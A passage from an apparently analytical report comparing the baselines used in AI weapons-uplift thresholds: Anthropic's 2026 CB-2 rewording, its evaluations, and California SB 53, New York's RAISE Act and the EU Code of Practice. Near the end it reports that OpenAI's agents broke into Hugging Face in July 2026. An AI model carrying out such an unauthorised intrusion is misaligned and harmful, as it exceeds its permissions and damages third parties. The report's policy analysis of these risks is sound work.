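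An uplift trial could measure both total and marginal uplift by comparing a group with the internet, a group with the internet and existing models, and a group that also has the new model. In the earlier example, the groups would score 10%, 30% and 34%. Detecting the total uplift of 24 points would take about 50 people per group, but detecting the 4 points added by the new model would take about 2,100. A trial of practical size could therefore support a threshold on total uplift but not one on marginal uplift.

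## A margin replaced by a level: Anthropic's 2026 weapons thresholds

A company that struggles to measure a margin can replace it with a fixed level. Anthropic did this in May 2026 with its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it gave attackers significant help. Now a model crosses it only if it could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but critics said it weakened the threshold.

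### Two thresholds without a baseline

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. The new version has two weapons thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. They cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the 2025 policy also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, as the ability to significantly help attackers, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

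Neither threshold kept the 2025 policy's comparison with the online resources of 2023 or named another baseline. A model's help still has to be measured against something, but the April wording didn't specify whether attackers would otherwise have no chatbots, the chatbots of 2023 or those of 2026.

### Why "significant help" is easy to give

A good research assistant helps any team of scientists, including one building a weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, may "save even experts in these domains substantial time". The chemical weapons specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview found it good at drawing together the scientific literature, which would also save an attacker time, but said it sometimes made careless reasoning errors that would lead to failure.

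Whether help like this is significant depends on what one measures. Suppose a weapons project takes 36 months, and the team spends six of them reading papers and analysing data. A model that cuts that time by 80% saves almost five months. This is a large gain on the task, but it shortens the project by only 13%, and if the team was going to fail at a later stage, it doesn't change the chance of success.

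Read literally, the April wording probably covered models that Anthropic had already released, because it required only that a model help, and a team with expert support can benefit from a lot of help. Anthropic did not read it that way, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2 because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. These weaknesses are good reasons to think that Mythos Preview could not replace a leading scientist, but they don't show that it would give a team of scientists no significant help.

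Claude Opus 4.7 also came out under the April wording. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, Anthropic decided that the model did not differ substantially from Opus 4.6 on any of the main risks.

### From helping a team to replacing a specialist

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 26 May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has the same weapons thresholds. CB-1 did not change, but a model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

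| CB-2 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Replaces "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much of the work | Not specified | The whole process, from design to dissemination |
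| Damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None named | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording still contains a comparison, because the model must enable something that would "otherwise" require recruiting a specialist. But the comparison now has little effect. By assumption, a team without a specialist cannot finish the project, so its chance of success without the model is close to zero, which turns the margin into a fixed level.

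A footnote defines the baseline as a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The baseline therefore clearly includes the chatbots of 2023, a point the 2025 policy left open. A model could also cross CB-2 even if a competitor's model could already replace a specialist, which Meta's 2025 test would not have allowed. The main text is less clear on this point because it refers to expertise that is "currently" the main barrier. If a rival's model supplied that expertise, the scarcity of specialists would no longer be the barrier, and under a literal reading no later model could cross the threshold. Anthropic presumably intends the footnote to prevent this.

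Four invented models show how the two wordings differ. Models A, B and D help with weapons far worse than COVID-19.

| Model | What it can do | April wording, read literally | May wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Halves the time that a team of experts spends on analysis | Crossed | Not crossed |
| B | Equals a leading specialist at design but not at later stages | Crossed | Not crossed |
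| C | Replaces a specialist throughout, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| D | Replaces a specialist throughout | Crossed | Crossed |

Model A shows the largest change. A team that already has a specialist doesn't need a substitute, so speeding up its work no longer counts towards CB-2. Suppose five weapons programmes worldwide employ such a specialist, and each has a 2% chance of success per year. On average, one succeeds every ten years. A model that doubles their chances raises the rate to one every five years without replacing any specialist. Anthropic concedes that it is uncertain how far Opus 4.8 could accelerate attackers who already have the expertise. Under the April wording, this uncertainty would have been a reason to doubt that the model was below the threshold.

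Model B shows a second gap. Hundreds of people may be able to guide a whole project, but many more can probably handle one stage of it. A model that covers the hardest stage lets a team recruit from this larger group, so it could greatly increase the number of capable teams while staying under CB-2.

### A clarification or a weaker threshold?

In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that the change clarified what it had always meant. It expected its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold to work for the new one too. In the policy's list of changes, however, it wrote that the change "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely.

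Anthropic's expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the two thresholds are equivalent. Even if the new threshold were higher, any model that fell short of the old one would also fall short of the new one. Anthropic's argument doesn't address whether some models that would have crossed the old threshold could fall short of the new one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and therefore a weakening of the policy. He disputes the assumption that a lack of world-class specialists is the only barrier that matters, arguing that several barriers together protect against such weapons and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He also doubts that a model has to cover the whole process to be dangerous. He can see why Anthropic might want the new position, but he objects mainly to its presenting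 the change as a clarification.

Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to reach for any model likely to exist soon, but "strictly" is slightly too strong. Model C crosses the new threshold only because Anthropic lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to about the same. Few real models would be in Model C's position, because a model able to replace a specialist for one weapon could probably help considerably with a worse one.

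The best defence of the change is that if every capable model gives significant help, a company can't use the old wording to tell when its models have become more dangerous. However, Anthropic could have solved this by keeping the margin and defining it, for example as halving the time a project takes. It could also have kept the old threshold and added the new one above it. The policy now has no threshold between helping a person with a science degree make a known weapon and replacing one of the world's leading experts.

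### The evidence each wording needs

The May wording of CB-2 also changed what Anthropic has to show to place a model below the threshold. Under the April wording, one strength was enough to put a model over it, so Anthropic had to show that the model gave experts little help with anything important. The May wording requires the model to manage the whole process, so Anthropic only has to show one serious weakness.

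Showing that a model has crossed the new threshold would be very hard. The natural experiment would compare teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist. Suppose judges score each team's plan, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the researchers accept the model as a substitute if its teams score less than half a point lower. If the model really is as good as the specialists, they would need about 50 teams in each group for an 80% chance of confirming it. That would take 50 world-leading specialists, and Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of how many exist, so nobody could repeat the trial for each new model.

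Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, with no trial involving people. It reasoned that Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, so the less capable Opus 4.8 had not either.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| Virology task 1, whole process | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Virology task 2, whole process | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| RNA design, best sequence | 10.06 | 11.22 |
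| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA prediction, top sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |

The first three tests concern CB-1 and the RNA tests concern CB-2. In the RNA tests, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model gets a small set of laboratory measurements and has to predict how well other sequences work and design better ones. Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, asking them to spend at most two to three hours on it. Matching their results is a much easier standard than matching world-leading specialists, who would also have far more time. Anthropic describes the ability this test measures as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel sequences.

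Using a stronger model as an upper limit is sound if the new model is no better on anything that matters. It also avoids the gradual drift of a rolling baseline, because the stronger model was itself judged against a fixed level. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* questions whether Opus 4.8 meets that condition, since it did better than Mythos Preview on tests of RNA prediction and of designing DNA fragments that get past the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders.

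Neither exception is strong evidence against the verdict. The lead in RNA prediction is small and disappears for the top sequences, where Anthropic thinks the test best separates recent models. On the DNA test, Opus 4.8 was well ahead on one of the five criteria, behind on two and level on two. The same critic makes a better point about the threshold, which Anthropic had just rewritten. Mythos Preview had fallen short on judgement and open-ended reasoning, which the automated tests hardly measure. These abilities were the ones most worth testing again because they set a leading specialist apart.

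Mowshowitz raises another worry about using Mythos Preview as the upper limit. A company could withhold a model because it is too dangerous and then use it to argue that the next model needs no extra precautions. He does not think this happened here because, as he understands it, Anthropic considered only Mythos Preview's cyberattack abilities too dangerous.

### What crossing CB-2 would change

For each threshold, the 2026 policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself and those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least as strong to more uses of its models and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. The industry recommendation goes further and would probably require security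 that can withstand well-resourced attackers.

The recommendations are also worded as margins. At both levels, a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic has replaced the margin in the CB-2 threshold but kept one in the standard for safeguards, with no baseline.

The 2026 policy also covers marginal risk. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that other companies' models already pose, but if this argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

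### Verdicts since May

Anthropic treated Opus 4.8 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 model. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from known weapons that remained with the model's safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible". In July, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification.

By October, Anthropic (2026) was also treating Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Sonnet 5.5 is the smaller, faster and cheaper counterpart to Claude Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 almost certainly has these capabilities too. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 without the stricter safeguards. CB-1 now applies to both its larger and its cheaper models, so it no longer does much to distinguish between them. Anthropic notes that it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place.

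The closest decision on CB-2 came in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers directly only to vetted users. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of replacing rare experts. Under the 2025 policy, a doubtful case counted as over the threshold. The 2026 policy calls for Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold, so a doubtful case can now count as below it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as before.

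## Baselines written into law: California, New York and the European Union

A company can reword its own threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026. A law is harder to change and applies the same wording to competing companies. California and New York have written a baseline into their AI laws, and the European Union has included several comparisons in a code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with its AI Act.

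### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. SB 53 sets no capability threshold but requires each large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk". The law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which dangers the thresholds should address.

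According to the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
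- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's harm threshold is absolute and far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under the law, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 does not specify how likely the harm must be, so one developer could regard a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as "material" and another could draw the line at 1 in 100.

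The second and third kinds of incident have no baseline. A billion-dollar cyberattack that a model carries out on its own counts even if criminals already had tools that could do the same. But help for human hackers mostly does not count, because a criminal who directs the model at each step is overseeing it. Most of the $68 billion in added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated would therefore fall outside the definition, which also counts only single large incidents.

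### The exclusion for public information

SB 53 has a baseline for information, which matters most for weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information in a model's output if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. It sets no minimum size, so the term covers small downloadable chatbots as well as the largest models.

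California's rule works as a pre-AI baseline. It excludes risk from information that anyone could find in a library or on a website, but counts the risk if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. A developer in California therefore cannot argue, as Meta's 2025 framework allowed, that its model adds little risk because similar models are already available.

The baseline has no fixed date, so it will include a paper published in 2027, whereas OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 would leave that paper out. The baseline rises as more science is published, but not as chatbots improve.

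Suppose a user asks at what temperature a common type of laboratory cell grows, and the model gives a number found in textbooks. The exclusion applies even if the user is planning serious harm, because the information is already public in the same form.

A user might describe a failed experiment in detail and upload a photograph, and the model might identify the likely mistake and suggest what to change. The exclusion does not apply because no public source explains what went wrong in that particular experiment. To meet the rest of the definition, the answer must still amount to expert-level help with a weapon and create a material risk of harm on the required scale. The Virology Capabilities Test, with its web-search filter, measures roughly this kind of ability.

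If a developer objects that the advice only combines facts from public manuals, the answer depends on what "substantially similar form" means. If each fact only had to be public somewhere, the exclusion would cover nearly everything, since models learn largely from public text, and "expert-level assistance" would have almost no effect. It makes more sense to ask whether a comparable answer is available ready-made. On that reading, a plan that a model assembles from 40 scientific papers can also count as expert-level assistance, even though every paper is public.

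Even on that reading, the exclusion can miss real uplift, because it compares pieces of information rather than people's chances of success. Suppose a project requires 100 answers, 95 of them public, and a novice needs eight hours to find each public one. The search takes 760 hours, or 19 weeks of full-time work, and the model does it in minutes. An uplift trial with a time limit would detect this help, but the exclusion, applied to one answer at a time, would remove the 95 public answers and so ignore the time saved. The omission could be large, since results on the virology task in Zhang and colleagues' trial suggested that much of the usual uplift may come from finding the right source.

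The line between AI and other sources is also not always clear. If someone copies a chatbot's answer onto a public forum, the forum is arguably "a source other than a foundation model", although a foundation model wrote the text. If such pages count, the baseline will gradually come to include AI-generated information. A specialised tool trained only on protein data is probably not a foundation model, so any information it makes public would also be part of the baseline.

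### What "materially contribute" requires

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. Another exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

California's causal test is weaker than Meta's earlier "uniquely enable", because a model can contribute materially even when an equally good one is available. Meta's April 2026 wording is much closer to California's.

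The definitions in SB 53 do not specify how large a contribution must be to count as material. If novices succeed 10% of the time with public sources and 12% with a model, a developer could argue that the model's contribution is material or that it is not. SB 53 specifies the baseline fairly well but does not specify the margin. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic specified the margin but left the baseline unclear.

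### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own term for the harms it covered, but the amended act uses California's "catastrophic risk" instead, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the bill text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the definition, the exclusion for public information and the requirement of material contribution match SB 53 almost word for word. The textbook fact and the tailored troubleshooting should therefore each be classified the same way under both laws.

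The two laws differ in what developers must report and who can interpret the wording. The penalties below come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the other entries come from the texts of the two laws.

| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" thresholds and safeguards | "In detail", how the developer "handles" them |
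| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| First yearly state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could presumably use that power to define "substantially similar form". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to certain definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of catastrophic risk. If New York's office acts first, companies that want a single framework for both states would probably follow its interpretation in California too.

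### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies that sign it a way to show they meet those duties. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this sets a rolling baseline for which risks count as systemic, because an ability that put a model at the frontier in 2025 may no longer do so in 2027, although it is no less dangerous.

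The Code describes weapons and cyberattack risks in relative terms, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, but it names no baseline. Companies define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. A company could therefore compare a new model with the internet alone or with existing models, but it has to justify its conclusion to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

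The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical, which Astra reached in September 2026, so the framework alone would not meet this requirement for Astra. OpenAI would have to define a further tier elsewhere, for example in its separate document on its legal duties.

### Comparison with a model that counts as safe

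The Code's most detailed comparison is between a new model and a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed the Code's full assessment, found the risk acceptable and reported this to the AI Office.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model, including its abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
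3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it creates no materially different scenario for harm, scores no higher on quick standard tests, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The company must allow a margin for uncertainty. If the model qualifies, the company can skip independent outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its safety report, but it still has to assess the model itself and explain the comparison to the AI Office.

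This suits a smaller or cheaper version of a model that a company has already assessed, where a second round of outside testing would add little. But the first condition also admits older models that nobody has assessed under the Code. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could qualify if OpenAI has no other reason to doubt its safety, even though the model outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

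The comparison could also drift, because companies may disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, these increases would add up, as with any rolling baseline. Whether the Code allows this depends on whether a model that skipped outside evaluation has completed "the full systemic risk assessment". The more natural reading is that it hasn't, because the Code describes what was skipped as part of the full assessment. On that reading, each new model must be compared with one that has been through the whole process or predates the Code, which limits the drift to one minor increase. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls the provision "pretty broad ranging" and cites it as one reason the Code concentrates on the most advanced models.

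### Where the Code leaves the baseline open

The Code does allow comparison with any rival's model when determining which models companies must protect from theft. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The baseline is post-AI and rolling, so each stronger open release exempts more models, whether or not its developer made it safe. The Code does not specify whether to compare capabilities overall or for each risk, which matters for a model that is weaker overall but better at virology.

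Williams and colleagues point out that it is less clear whether a company can use the same argument to weaken its safeguards against misuse. The Code probably does not allow a company to relax them just because a rival's model is equally dangerous, but no sentence rules this out. The drafters included an exemption based on downloadable models in the commitment on security but not in the one on safety. They also required detailed knowledge of any reference model, which companies seldom have about a competitor's. A company could respond that the Code suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market when analysing a risk, but this argument is weaker.

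The table sets out the comparison in each provision.

| Provision | Compared with | Kind of baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York: information from a model | Public sources other than foundation models | Pre-AI, undated |
| California and New York: autonomous attacks, loss of control | Nothing | None (absolute) |
| EU: help with weapons and cyberattacks | Not specified | Left to the company |
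| EU: lighter duties for similar models | A model that counts as safe | Another AI model |
| EU: exemption from security duties | Any downloadable model | Post-AI, rolling |

### Applied or interpreted by December 2026

No court or regulator appears to have publicly interpreted any of these baselines as of early December 2026. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, Campos expected the AI Office to enforce the rules gradually, and there seems to be no public decision on what counts as a safe reference model.

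The one prominent test of California's law, SB 53, concerned its harm threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the law did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because most kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

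California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The claim rests on how OpenAI tested its models, so a court could decide it without considering what counts as publicly accessible information.

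*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the implementation of SB 53 as unfinished and expects California's choices to affect AI policy elsewhere. For now, developers interpret the exclusion themselves. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer with a defensible reading of "substantially similar form" faces little legal risk. The state's first annual incident report, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, which are unlikely to reveal how any developer applied the exclusion.
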